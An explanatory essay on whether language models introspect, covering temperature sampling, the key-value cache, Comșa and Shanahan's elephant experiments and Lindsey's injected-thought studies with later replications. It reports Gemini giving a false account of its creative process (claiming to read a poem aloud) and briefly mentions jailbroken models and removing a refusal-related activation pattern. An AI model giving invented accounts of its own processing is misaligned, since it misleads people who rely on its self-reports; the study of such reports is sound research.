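# Whether a Language Model That Reads Its Own Earlier Output Is Introspecting

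## How a language model produces text and what it can read back

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It can often answer questions about itself, and one way is to read what it has just written. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as introspection, the word philosophers and psychologists use for a person's way of learning about their own mind. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Gemini Pro 1.0, a Google model, to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge whether its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. At a low temperature, the model wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", remarked that the sentence was simple and factual, and answered LOW. At a high temperature, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded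 across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH.

Both answers were right, but the model has no direct access to the setting, as Comșa and Shanahan point out, and nobody had trained it to detect the setting. It based its guesses on the text it had already produced in the same conversation, and anyone who had read the two sentences could have made the same guess. Whether the model had any information that such a reader lacked depends on how it produces text.

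### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Krishnamurthy's (2026) review, *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, gives 50,000 to 100,000 tokens as a typical vocabulary. The model chooses each token using the text in its context window, which includes the user's question, any documents that came with it, and everything the model has written so far. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists a context window of a million tokens for the company's newest models.

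Suppose the context is "The dog chased". The model converts each token into a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in Meta's Llama 3 8B), which a stack of layers then reworks. At each layer, an operation called attention brings information into each position's list from that position and earlier ones, but never from later ones. The numbers the model computes along the way are called its activations. The model uses the last layer's list at the last position to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, and appends it to the context. The process then repeats with the longer context. The model's weights, the numbers set in training, stay the same throughout.

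Temperature comes in at the point where scores become probabilities. If token *i* has score *zᵢ* and the temperature is τ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Krishnamurthy works through a toy vocabulary of three tokens that might follow "The dog chased", with scores of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". The formula gives these probabilities:

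| Temperature | cat | ball | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

(The review's values for "cat", 0.90 at the low setting and 0.46 at the high setting, are arithmetic errors.) Lowering the temperature towards zero makes the top-scoring token certain to be chosen, while raising it without limit makes every token in the vocabulary equally likely.

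The order of the steps matters for the elephant case because the model computes its scores before they are divided by τ. For a given context, the activations and the scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 are therefore the same at any temperature. The temperature can change only which token is drawn. "Car" is about ten times as likely at a temperature of 2 as at 0.5, so drawing it is fair evidence of a high setting. "Cat" is only 1.7 times as likely at 0.5 as at 2, so drawing it is weak evidence of a low setting. This evidence accumulates over a dozen or more tokens, and a sentence like the one about relentless hordes makes the setting clear.

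### What carries over to the next step

The next step uses the text so far, including the token just drawn, and a store of intermediate results. At each layer, attention computes two more lists of numbers for every token: a key, which determines how much weight later tokens give to that position, and a value, which is the content they take from it. A token's keys and values stay the same as the text grows, because no position draws on later ones, so the software can keep them instead of computing them again. Engineers call this store the key-value cache, and its contents are cached activations.

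An internal state at one moment can therefore reach a later self-report in two ways. It can influence which token the model writes, and later steps can then read that token. Call this the token route. It can also influence the keys and values at its position, which later steps can use whatever token came out of the draw. Call this the cache route. The token route is narrow. One choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits of information, whereas the cache entry for a single token in Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model, takes up 136 kilobytes, according to Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*. (Storage is an upper limit, of course, and says little about how much of the entry a later step puts to use.)

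The temperature setting can affect the model's later computation only through the tokens that are sampled. The cache stores keys and values, which are computed from the inputs to each layer. The final scores are computed after the last layer, so neither they nor temperature's effect on them enters the cache. Other internal states can persist there. When the model writes "cat", the activations behind that choice may also hold traces of "ball" as a possible alternative, and some of those traces can remain in the cache even though they don't appear in the text.

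In ordinary use, a model's cache holds no private record independent of the transcript. Krishnamurthy describes the draw of each token as the only random event in generation, so the current cache and the drawn token determine the next cache. Because the transcript records every draw, the text and the weights together determine the entire cache. A fresh copy of the same model can therefore rebuild it from the transcript alone.

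This is how language models take in any text. *InfoFlow KV* (2026), a paper on faster processing of long inputs, describes the usual procedure. The model computes keys and values for all of the supplied context in a single pass, then adds one entry for each token it generates. The fresh copy therefore computes in one pass the entries that the original added token by token.

Qasim and colleagues tested this on six models of between 135 million and 4 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Each model wrote 30 tokens with its cache, then started over without it, recomputing everything at each step. The models always chose the top-scoring token, and the two outputs matched token for token. The test was small, but the result also follows from the architecture, because the keys and values are fixed functions of the activations, which are fixed functions of the tokens. The match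 is guaranteed only if the computer does the arithmetic in the same order both times. On a busy server the order can vary, and the resulting rounding differences could occasionally change which of two closely scored tokens the model chooses.

The text also no longer determines the cache if someone alters the activations. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues did this in *Latent Introspection* (2026) by adding the pattern for a concept while a model was computing its cache. Without such changes, anyone with both the transcript and the weights can recompute everything in the cache. Users ordinarily have only the transcript, so they can't.

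A different model is in much the same position as the user. Comșa and Shanahan observe that any language model given another's conversation history will continue as if it had been the speaker all along. It would have the same tokens as the original model but its own activations. The two authors worry that even without a swap, a report about an earlier turn may not come from the entity that was in the state it describes, because one can think of the model as a new instance at every turn, with the history as its input. To limit this problem, they asked for the elephant sentence and the verdict in a single response. Rebuilding the cache partly eases the worry, at least when the weights are the same, because the new instance computes the same activations the old one would have had. This doesn't settle whether the new instance is the same entity.

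### Reasoning, prefill and missing text

Not everything in the context window is what it appears to be from outside. Written reasoning, often called chain of thought, is text a model produces on the way to its answer, whether or not the user gets to see it. It goes into the context like any other output, so the model can read it back while composing the answer. A prefill is text that someone else has placed in the model's turn as if the model had written it. In Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide for developers who used older Claude models, the developer supplies the opening words of the reply and the model continues from there. (Confusingly, engineers also call the single pass over a supplied context "prefilling", which has nothing to do with putting words in the model's mouth.)

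The company that runs a model partly decides how much of its own earlier text the model can read back. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, written reasoning is always on in that model, and by default the response omits the reasoning text. Developers' software passes the reasoning back on later turns, in blocks tied to a particular model and conversation. The model's context may therefore include much of its own writing that the user has never read, and a copy of the model given only the transcript on the user's screen would then build a different cache. If the conversation moves to a model that cannot read those blocks, the service drops them and the new model works from what remains.

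The elephant case is already slightly dated. Anthropic instructs developers to omit the temperature from requests to Claude Fable 5.2, and requests with a prefill return an error, so an outside experimenter cannot readily vary either on that model. The case is still useful because every step in it is visible.

### The ordinary idea of introspection

In philosophy, introspection is a way of learning about one's own mental states while they are going on or just afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) warns that "No simple characterization is widely accepted", but it lists minimum conditions that nearly all philosophers share. The process must aim at knowledge of a mind, the mind must be one's own and no one else's, and the state must be present or very recent. Many want to add further conditions, and one of the entry's examples shows why. A woman who discovers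 that she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror has learned something true about her present state of mind, but few people would call this introspection.

The elephant sentence seems much like that mirror, because a reader who can spot a high temperature in the model's sentence can spot it in anyone's. The encyclopedia's condition about one's own mind excludes any process that works similarly on oneself and on others. Calling a temperature setting a mental state is also somewhat questionable. Comșa and Shanahan use the term "internal states" instead, partly to avoid suggesting that the model is conscious.

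Textbook accounts add two features that would distinguish introspection from looking in a mirror. One is immediacy, which means that nothing outside the mind stands between a person and the state they know about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) separates two senses of this. My awareness of a state is epistemically direct if I need not be aware of something else first, and metaphysically direct if no event or process lies between the state and my awareness of it. My knowledge that it rained last night, which I get from seeing the wet pavement, is indirect in both senses. So is the model's judgment about its temperature, which it gets from reading the sentence.

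The other mark is privileged access, a better way of learning about one's own states than any outsider has. The same entry explains it with the claims that self-knowledge is especially secure and that people sometimes gain it by a method only the person concerned can use.

Philosophers do not agree on these marks. If they did, the elephant case would fail and there would be little left to discuss. Most accept some form of privileged access, but a minority have denied it. Gilbert Ryle, for example, argued in 1949 that we have an advantage in knowing our own minds largely because we are always around to observe our own behaviour. Immediacy has less support. Many philosophers think that direct detection of mental states is impossible, or at least absent from some central cases of introspection, and some theories hold that people come to know their own minds in much the way they come to know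 other people's. It would be odd to hold a language model to a standard that human beings may not meet.

Comșa and Shanahan count the elephant case as introspection because the setting shaped the sentence and the sentence led to a correct report. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, does not. He calls it "pseudo-introspective" when a model learns about itself only by reading its own outputs.

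Even if everyone agreed on a definition of introspection, it would still be unclear whether to trust a model's reports about itself. Models learn from writing in which people describe their inner lives, and they can produce similar descriptions without having the states described. Someone who relies on a model's account of its own state needs to know whether the account would have changed if the state had been different. They also need to know whether they can learn anything from it that they couldn't learn by reading the transcript carefully. A report based entirely on earlier outputs may vary with the state but add little to such a reading.

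## Inferring the temperature setting from one's own sentence

Comșa and Shanahan set two conditions for introspection. The self-report must accurately describe an internal state or mechanism of the model, and a causal process must link that state or mechanism to the report. A self-report that would have changed if the state had been different already meets most of this standard. They call their conception lightweight because it does not require the model to know its states immediately, or better than anyone else could. They use "internal" loosely, for whatever happens out of the user's sight.

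Their framework resembles a broader one in *What forms could introspective systems take?* (Kammerer and Frankish, 2023), which was meant to apply to animals, machines and even aliens. The paper defines introspection as any process that gives a system a representation of its current mental states, provided the system can use that information for "online behavioural control", meaning to regulate what it is doing at the time. For example, someone who notices a strong temptation to start an argument can leave the room.

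This definition includes much that other philosophers would exclude, such as applying to oneself the everyday psychology one uses on other people. Kammerer and Frankish place possible forms of introspection on a scale from direct to indirect. A mercury thermometer represents temperature directly, whereas the pixels of a phone's weather app represent it through a long chain of steps, and introspection could be like either. Stoljar, in *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, objects that a definition this general does not pick out a research programme.

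Kammerer and Frankish set a limit on what counts as introspection, and the elephant case falls close to it. They say that a scientist who works out their own mental states by applying a theory to behavioural data or brain scans is not introspecting. A model does something similar when it applies what it has learned from its training text about how temperature affects writing to its own sentence. But they exclude the scientist on practical grounds, because with present technology the method would not usually supply information in time to guide behaviour. The model already has access to its sentence and could act on its verdict at once, perhaps by warning the user to check its figures. The model's method would therefore probably count as introspection under their definition. It is less clear whether temperature would count as a mental state, even though they include machine analogues of beliefs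 and emotions.

Kammerer and Frankish's definition allows for introspection that badly misdescribes its target, but Comșa and Shanahan's requires a report to be accurate. If a model reasons about its sentence in the usual way and gets the temperature wrong, its report is not introspective under the second definition.

### The elephant poem

Comșa and Shanahan first tried a task on which people seem to introspect. They asked Gemini Pro 1.5, at its default temperature of 1.0, to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model wrote six lines in rhyming couplets, beginning "Gentle giants, grey and grand", and then listed six steps: brainstorming, imagery, sound, theme, structure and rhyme, and revision. For the revision step, it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times and adjusted the wording until it felt right.

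Gemini cannot read a poem aloud before sending it, so that part of its report is false. Comșa and Shanahan reject the whole report because they think mimicry explains it far better. The training text contains many people's accounts of how they wrote something, and the model could have produced another one whatever had happened inside it. They do concede that "thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" might correspond to activations that represent those characteristics, and that the rhymes in the first lines helped to cause the rhymes in later ones. Revision might also be a fair description of what a model does if it reasons in writing before it answers, though this one did not.

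Two more samples in their appendix, both from Gemini 1.0, support this explanation better than the reading aloud does. Both have the same request and the same first four lines of the poem. Because the text so far fixes a model's activations, Gemini must have done the same computation to write those lines. Yet in one account it began with a central image of elephants on the savanna, and in the other it began by listing their characteristics, the first of seven steps. The difference between the accounts cannot reflect any difference in how the model wrote the shared lines, though both might be loose descriptions of a single process.

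### The temperature judgement

Mimicry is a less likely explanation when a model reports its temperature. People have no sampling temperature, so the training text contains no human reports of one to imitate. The model cannot have memorised the setting either, because whoever calls the model chooses it each time. But it could have learned what temperature does and seen examples of text produced at different settings.

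Comșa and Shanahan tested Gemini Pro 1.0 because its output varied more with temperature than that of the newer Gemini Pro 1.5. When they asked the model to estimate its sampling temperature, it usually denied having one, and sometimes it confused the setting with body temperature. They then told it that it was a language model with such a parameter and asked whether the setting was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it guessed low on the basis of its "recent responses", although the only response so far was the one it was writing. At 1.5, it rambled about "shadow parameters" and gave no estimate. It answered correctly at both settings only when they had it write a sentence about elephants first.

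The temperature setting affects which tokens the software draws, and so the style of the sentence. The model then reasons about that style, and the reasoning leads to its verdict. The setting's effect on style is well known, and *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) notes that a lower temperature makes text less diverse. Here the whole causal chain is visible in the response, though Comșa and Shanahan point out that the reasoning could equally take place in a monologue hidden from the user.

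The chain does not always produce the right answer. The appendix has ten more responses at the high temperature, eight ending in HIGH and two in LOW. Comșa and Shanahan chose to include those two as examples of error, so the eight-to-two split is not an accuracy rate. In several of the eight, the elephant sentence is quite ordinary and the reflection after it reveals the setting. One begins "Powerful matriarchs lead herds of exceptionally intelligent elephants" and then breaks down into phrases such as "mercury syntactic correctness unable varnish metallurgy" before it reaches HIGH. By then the model has much more evidence than the sentence it was asked to judge.

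Comșa and Shanahan keep everything within one response, which they treat as a single operation by the conversational agent, to avoid doubts about whether a model is still the same entity on a later turn. This restriction is a decision about how to count entities, since a model reads its earlier text in much the same way whether or not a new turn has begun. A simpler reason for it is that each request in their set-up carries its own temperature, so the setting stays constant within a response but can change between turns. A verdict given one turn later might describe a setting that no longer applied.

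### Why only the text can carry the setting

Suppose two people send Gemini the elephant request, one at a temperature of 0.5 and the other at 1.5, and both happen to get "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth". Temperature acts only after the model has computed its scores, so as long as the software draws the same tokens, the two copies go through the same computation. If the reflections match as well, the two copies are in the same state when they reach the verdict, and no amount of training would enable the model to tell which setting it is running at.

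The verdicts may still differ because the software also samples them at different temperatures. Suppose the score for LOW is 2 points higher than the score for HIGH and no other token is likely to be sampled. The copy at 0.5 will then answer HIGH about 2% of the time, and the copy at 1.5 about 21% of the time. Most of those extra HIGHs are accurate, and the high setting helped cause them, but the model has not inferred anything.

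Taken literally, the lightweight definition would count such lucky draws as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan ask elsewhere for a "relevant" causal connection, so excluding these draws depends on the word "relevant". Presumably the temperature setting must affect the model's verdict by providing evidence about itself, as it does when the model reasons from an odd sentence to a high temperature.

### Estimating temperature from the tokens drawn

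To see how much evidence the tokens provide, suppose that at every step the model has three tokens to choose from, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 0.5, dividing the scores by the temperature gives 4, 2 and 0. The exponentials of these numbers are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 63.0, so the top token has a probability of 54.6/63.0, or 0.867. At a temperature of 2, the exponentials are 2.72, 1.65 and 1, and the top token's probability falls to 0.506.

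| Token | Probability at 0.5 | Probability at 2 | What drawing it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (score 2) | 0.867 | 0.506 | Low setting, 1.7 to 1 |
| Second (score 1) | 0.117 | 0.307 | High setting, 2.6 to 1 |
| Third (score 0) | 0.016 | 0.186 | High setting, 11.7 to 1 |

Now suppose that five draws produce the tokens ranked 1, 1, 3, 2 and 1. The probability of this sequence is the product of the five separate probabilities:

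- at 0.5: 0.867³ × 0.117 × 0.016 ≈ 0.0012
- at 2: 0.506³ × 0.307 × 0.186 ≈ 0.0074

The sequence is about six times as probable at the high setting. Someone who initially thought the two settings equally likely should now be about 86% confident that the temperature is high. Most of the evidence comes from the third token, which shifts the odds from nearly 3 to 1 in favour of the low setting to 4 to 1 in favour of the high one.

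*Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) derives a more general method, which finds the temperature at which the observed tokens would have been most probable. At that temperature, the scores of the tokens actually drawn add up to the total one would expect:

Σᵢ uᵢ(drawn) = Σᵢ E[uᵢ | T]

Here uᵢ is a token's score at step *i*, and E[uᵢ | T] is the average score of a token drawn at temperature T. In the example, the drawn scores add up to 7, or 1.4 per draw. The expected score is 1.85 at a temperature of 0.5 and 1.32 at a temperature of 2, and it equals 1.4 at a temperature of about 1.6.

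This method needs the model's own scores at every step. Anyone with the model's weights can compute them, but the text alone is not enough. Gemini cited no scores in its stated reasons, only style: whether the sentence was simple, factual or whimsical. Anyone can judge the style of any model's text without the scores, but they can easily mistake an unusual sentence for an improbable one. If a user asks for a crazy sentence, crazy words get high scores, so drawing them is little evidence of a high temperature. The likelihood calculation allows for this because the scores already take the request into account. A judge of style has to allow for it separately, and models often fail to do so. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, found that when asked for a "crazy" sentence, models often judged the temperature to be HIGH even when it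 was low.

In one of the two errors in Comșa and Shanahan's appendix, by contrast, Gemini wrote "All montane african elephants prefer the grassland ecobiome" at the high temperature and answered LOW because its output was short and simple. The sentence is short, but "ecobiome" is an improbable choice for any model at a low temperature, and a likelihood calculation would probably have given it about the same weight as the third-ranked token in the example.

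### Whether temperature belongs to the model

One could accept all of this and still deny that the verdict is about the model. According to *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), temperature "does not change what the model knows", only how the decoding procedure explores the probabilities the model has supplied. Decoding turns those probabilities into text, and the software that does this is often called the sampler. If temperature is a state of the sampler, the model has learned something about software attached to it rather than about itself, much as a typist might infer from the page that a key is sticking.

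Comșa and Shanahan could reply that the system people talk to includes the sampler, since it would produce no text without one. The temperature setting is also hidden from most users (though not from the developer who chose it), which is roughly what Comșa and Shanahan mean by "internal". Whether the report counts as introspective would then depend on where one draws the system's boundary, which the lightweight definition leaves open.

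How a model is deployed also affects what a correct temperature report shows. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) describes methods that choose the temperature from the context, either once per example or at each token. If the text alone determines the setting, two copies with the same text must have the same temperature, and a model could in principle work it out without considering style. Some providers no longer let users choose the temperature, and *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) flags 33 models that reject or ignore a requested value. If a provider keeps the setting constant, a correct report might repeat something the model learned in training.

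The lightweight account does not depend on temperature, however. Comșa and Shanahan also mention a method by Lin and colleagues for estimating a model's uncertainty, which generates several answers to a question and measures how similar they are. A model could do this without showing the user the answers, then report the result. Its scores already reflect its uncertainty about the next token before any sampling, so the objection about the sampler is much weaker here. But the model would still be learning about itself by reading its own outputs, and anyone who thinks this cannot be introspection would reject this example too.

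### Whether they rejected the poem too quickly

Temperature leaves no trace in the activations, but a plan for a poem might. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's next line ended in "rabbit". Patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing those patterns and adding one for "green" changed the ending only when the researchers did it at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding the pattern for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. If Gemini works similarly, "structure and rhyme", and perhaps even "brainstorming", may describe its writing better than Comșa and Shanahan supposed.

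It is not clear how common such planning is. The Anthropic researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, report it in all 23 open models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. They altered the activations at a single token near the end of the first line. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when they steered it towards a different rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The words leading up to the rhyme changed too, which suggests that the model was preparing for it.

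Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found less evidence of planning. They could read the coming rhyme from larger models' activations at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. When they replaced its line-break activations with those from a poem with a different rhyme, up to 63% of its lines took the new rhyme. The other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, kept relying on the last word of the first line. This may also explain some of Maar and colleagues' successes, because steering at that word could change the sound the model later uses for the rhyme, without the model having planned a particular ending.

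Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that Qwen-3 models often identify a rhyme ahead of time but seldom build the line towards it. In models of at most 2.6 billion parameters, Jacopin found no plan at the line break. Replacing all the activations there changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin thinks this limits the Anthropic finding but doesn't refute it.

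A large commercial model like Gemini Pro 1.5 may therefore plan its rhymes, and dismissing its description of its process as almost certainly invented was too hasty. But for Comșa and Shanahan, an accurate description is not enough, because the planning must also help cause the report. A model trained on many poets' accounts of choosing rhymes in advance might claim to do the same whether or not it does. Gemini gave two different accounts of the same four opening lines, which suggests that its reports do not follow its processing closely, so Comșa and Shanahan's rejection still looks right for the reports they collected.

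An experiment could test the causal link directly, though no similar test could work for temperature. Researchers could add the pattern for "green" at the line break, keep only the poems in which the word never appears, and ask the model which endings it had considered. If it named "green" more often than it does without the added pattern, the text alone could not explain the difference, so the information must have come through the cached activations.

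## The requirement that the route stay inside the model

The proposed test with "green" works only if the model cannot find the answer by reading its own poem. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey builds a similar restriction into his definition. For a model's description of its own state to show introspective awareness, it must meet four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the description is true.
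- **Grounding:** the description causally depends on the state, and would change if the state did.
- **Internality:** the state's influence on the description stays inside the model and does not pass through its sampled outputs.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers the state as a state of its own, before or while reporting it, and does not merely put it into words.

The first two are close to Comșa and Shanahan's definition, and the model that wrote about relentless hordes meets them. It fails the third.

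Lindsey illustrates the fourth criterion with an example in which researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that make it say "love". The model may begin with an ordinary "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because that is now the most likely next word. It could do this without recognising a thought about love before the sentence ended. Lindsey therefore prefers to ask whether the model notices any unexpected thought. A tendency to say "love" doesn't by itself produce a "yes", so some further step must connect the two. He accepts that this is only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

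### Two conditions in one requirement

Lindsey states the internality requirement in two sentences, referred to here as the route condition and the inference condition. The route condition, which is about causes, is that the state's influence "should not route through the model's sampled outputs". The inference condition, which is about evidence, is that a response does not demonstrate introspective awareness if the description "can be inferred from its prior outputs".

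His two examples fail both. A jailbroken model, which a user has tricked into ignoring its training, may realise what has happened from its strange earlier answers. A steered model, whose activations researchers have altered so that it keeps returning to one concept, may notice this after a few sentences. Each model learns about its state from its own text, which contains the evidence.

An answer can fail one condition and still meet the other, however. In one of Lindsey's failed trials, the model had the pattern for "ocean" in its activations and replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Suppose the researchers stop the injection and ask again, and the model answers that it notices a thought about the ocean. Anyone who had read the first reply could have guessed this, so the second answer fails the inference condition. But the model may have drawn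 it from the cached activations that the injection left behind. To test this, the researchers could replace the first reply with a plain denial, keep the cache entries from the injected question, and ask again. If the model names the ocean just as often, the ocean remark in the first reply contributed little and the answer meets the route condition.

People can often introspect on a feeling that others can also see. A woman who notices that she feels angry is still introspecting even if her anger shows on her face. The route condition therefore seems the better guide to whether a model is introspecting, and the inference condition works better as a rule about what we can prove from a transcript. Lindsey's wording allows this, since he describes all four criteria as tests of whether a response demonstrates introspective awareness and notes that a model could introspect without showing it.

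In the opposite case, the next word of a report depends partly on sampled output that does not reveal it. If a model has written "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is about", those words make a noun much more likely to come next, but nobody can infer from them which noun. Almost every report longer than a word has this feature.

### The injected-thoughts experiment

Lindsey's main experiment looks for cases where the model detects a concept before the text contains any sign of it. He picked 50 words at random, gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by each word, and recorded its activations just before the reply. He then subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern that roughly represents the concept.

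He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection began just before this question and continued throughout the reply. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the replies. To succeed, a reply had to be coherent, report an injected thought before mentioning the injected word, and name the right concept.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. With no injection, Anthropic's production models made no false claims in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, still far below 20%. But the 20% is the best result from a search over layers and strengths, and most trials failed even there.

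One failure shows why it matters whether the model reports detecting a thought before it names the concept. With "amphitheaters" injected at a later layer, the model first denied detecting anything, then wrote, "My current mental state feels like my typical amphitheaters wait, that's odd", and only then changed its answer to yes. It had apparently noticed its own slip, as the steered model in Lindsey's example does. But with "constellations", Opus 4.1 began with "Yes, I detect an injected thought!" and named the concept afterwards.

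The rule leaves a small gap because it covers only the injected word. With "poetry" injected, Opus 4.1 described "a gentle intrusion or a whisper" before it mentioned poetry. It had already claimed to feel something like an injected thought, so the phrase cannot explain the detection, but it might have helped the model name the word.

Lindsey also tested whether the model says yes only because that lets it talk about the concept. He added a line inviting it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and it still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. Explaining the set-up seems to matter more. When he left the explanation out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept.

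Opus 4.1, from 2025, is several generations behind Anthropic's current models. Outsiders cannot alter a Claude model's activations, so most later work uses models with downloadable weights. The results vary. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a LessWrong post, reports no success in 400 injection trials under Lindsey's criteria, but that test used only two concepts and a compressed version of the model. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tried 821 concepts on the same model and on Qwen3-235B. At the best layer, Llama reported an injection in 32% of its coherent replies and Qwen in 54%, with no false reports in 80 control trials. Lederman and Mahowald scored detection and naming separately, which is more lenient than requiring a reply to meet every criterion at once.

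### Detecting sooner than naming

Each token of a report depends on the tokens before it, so only the first could meet a strict version of the route condition. A more workable version would be to check, for each part of the report, whether the earlier text supplied the information in that part.

For Lindsey's task there are two parts, and the probability of a full success is a product:

P(yes and right name) = P(yes) × P(right name, given yes)

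Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, measured the rates of detection and full success in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Gemma detected 10.8% of injections and achieved full success in 4.6% of trials, so it named the right concept in about 43% of its detections. When they removed an activation pattern associated with refusing requests, detection rose about sixfold, to 63.8%, and full success rose to 24.1%. Gemma then named the right concept in about 38% of its detections, close to the earlier rate. False claims also rose, from none to 7.3%. Macar and colleagues found that detection and naming depend on largely separate mechanisms, with naming in later layers.

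Lederman and Mahowald go further and argue that the model detects that something is unusual but not what it is. If it had partial access to the concept, its wrong guesses should resemble the right answer. Instead, "apple" made up 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was Llama's most common wrong guess too. Qwen seems to treat "apple" as a default noun, and gives it a probability of 97% when told simply to name a word.

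In many of Qwen's replies, the first token already showed whether the model was reporting an injection. Wrong guesses about the injected concept came about 12 words in. Correct ones came later, after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 when it was at layer 35. Lederman and Mahowald infer from this timing that the model gives a default answer unless the injection has had time to push it towards the right one.

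This delay is a problem for the inference condition. By the time the model names the concept, it may have written 40 words under the influence of the injection, and those words may already hint at the concept. If a careful reader could guess the concept from them, naming it would not demonstrate introspective awareness, though the opening "yes" still might.

A further experiment comes close to the imagined ocean case. In the standard set-up, the model's first turn is just "Ok." Lederman and Mahowald replaced this with the concept word, such as "Bread.", so that the answer already appeared to be part of the model's own text. Without an injection, neither model ever claimed to detect one. With an injection, the word helped naming more than detection at every layer. Qwen's correct naming at layer 35 rose from 6% to 24%, while its largest gain in detection was from 23% to 34%. In these trials,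 the name is available from the text, but detection still depends on the injection.

### Whether the injection only makes the model unsure

A rival account does without detection altogether. Sridharan, in *Introspection or entropy?*, another LessWrong post, argues that injection makes a model less certain of its answers in general. Let *d* be the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". If these are the only two possible answers and the temperature is 1, then

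P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Suppose an injection shrinks every such gap to a third of its size. With invented starting values, the effect on two questions would be:

| Question | *d* before | P(yes) before | *d* after | P(yes) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −4 | 1.8% | −1.33 | 21% |
| Is the Earth flat? | −12 | 0.0006% | −4 | 1.8% |

The model would now report an injected thought about a fifth of the time and still almost never say that the Earth is flat, even though the injection had shrunk both gaps by the same proportion. Lindsey injected concepts during unrelated questions and found no increase in yes answers, but he counted answers, and a change like the one in the second row could easily be too small to show up in a count.

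Once the model has said "yes", it needs to name a concept to finish the sentence. The injection is still running, and it makes the word for the injected concept more likely. Sridharan calls this "concept leakage". On this account, a model that said "yes" only out of uncertainty goes on to name the correct concept, and the whole reply looks like introspection.

There is good evidence for the second step. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) describes a test in which the evaluator supplied the words "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and the start of the next sentence, leaving the model to predict only the concept. With "lightning" injected, two models of different design, Mamba-3 and Nemotron, both ranked "lightning" first. Without the injection, they ranked it 18,967th and 25,338th, respectively. Across all the concepts, Mamba-3 ranked the right word first in 49 of 101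 cases and Nemotron in 93 of 99. The models had not detected the injection on their own, since the evaluator had written the "yes". Lindsey himself thinks it unsurprising that a model names the concept once it has noticed the injection.

The evidence for the first step is weaker. Sridharan asked 14 open models for one-word answers and compared how far injection moved them towards "yes" on the detection question and on factual questions whose correct answer was plainly "no". The average difference was close to zero (0.013 points of score), but models varied widely, from 4.1 points in favour of detection in one small Qwen model to 2.8 points against it in a larger one. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues had already raised a similar concern about yes-or-no questions in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), using Llama 3.1 8B.

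Sridharan then asked about one concept while injecting another. No model moved significantly further towards "yes" when the two concepts matched than when they differed. This counts against the view that models identify the injected concept before answering, but it is what Lederman and Mahowald would expect if detection does not depend on content.

Sridharan also concludes that these models fail the internality requirement, but that doesn't follow from Lindsey's wording. A one-word answer can't depend on earlier words in the reply, and a general loss of confidence takes place inside the model as much as a detection does. If the uncertainty account is right, the "yes" meets the third criterion and fails the fourth, much as "love" does. The internality requirement excludes reports that depend on the model's earlier output, but meeting it doesn't show that a report comes from self-awareness.

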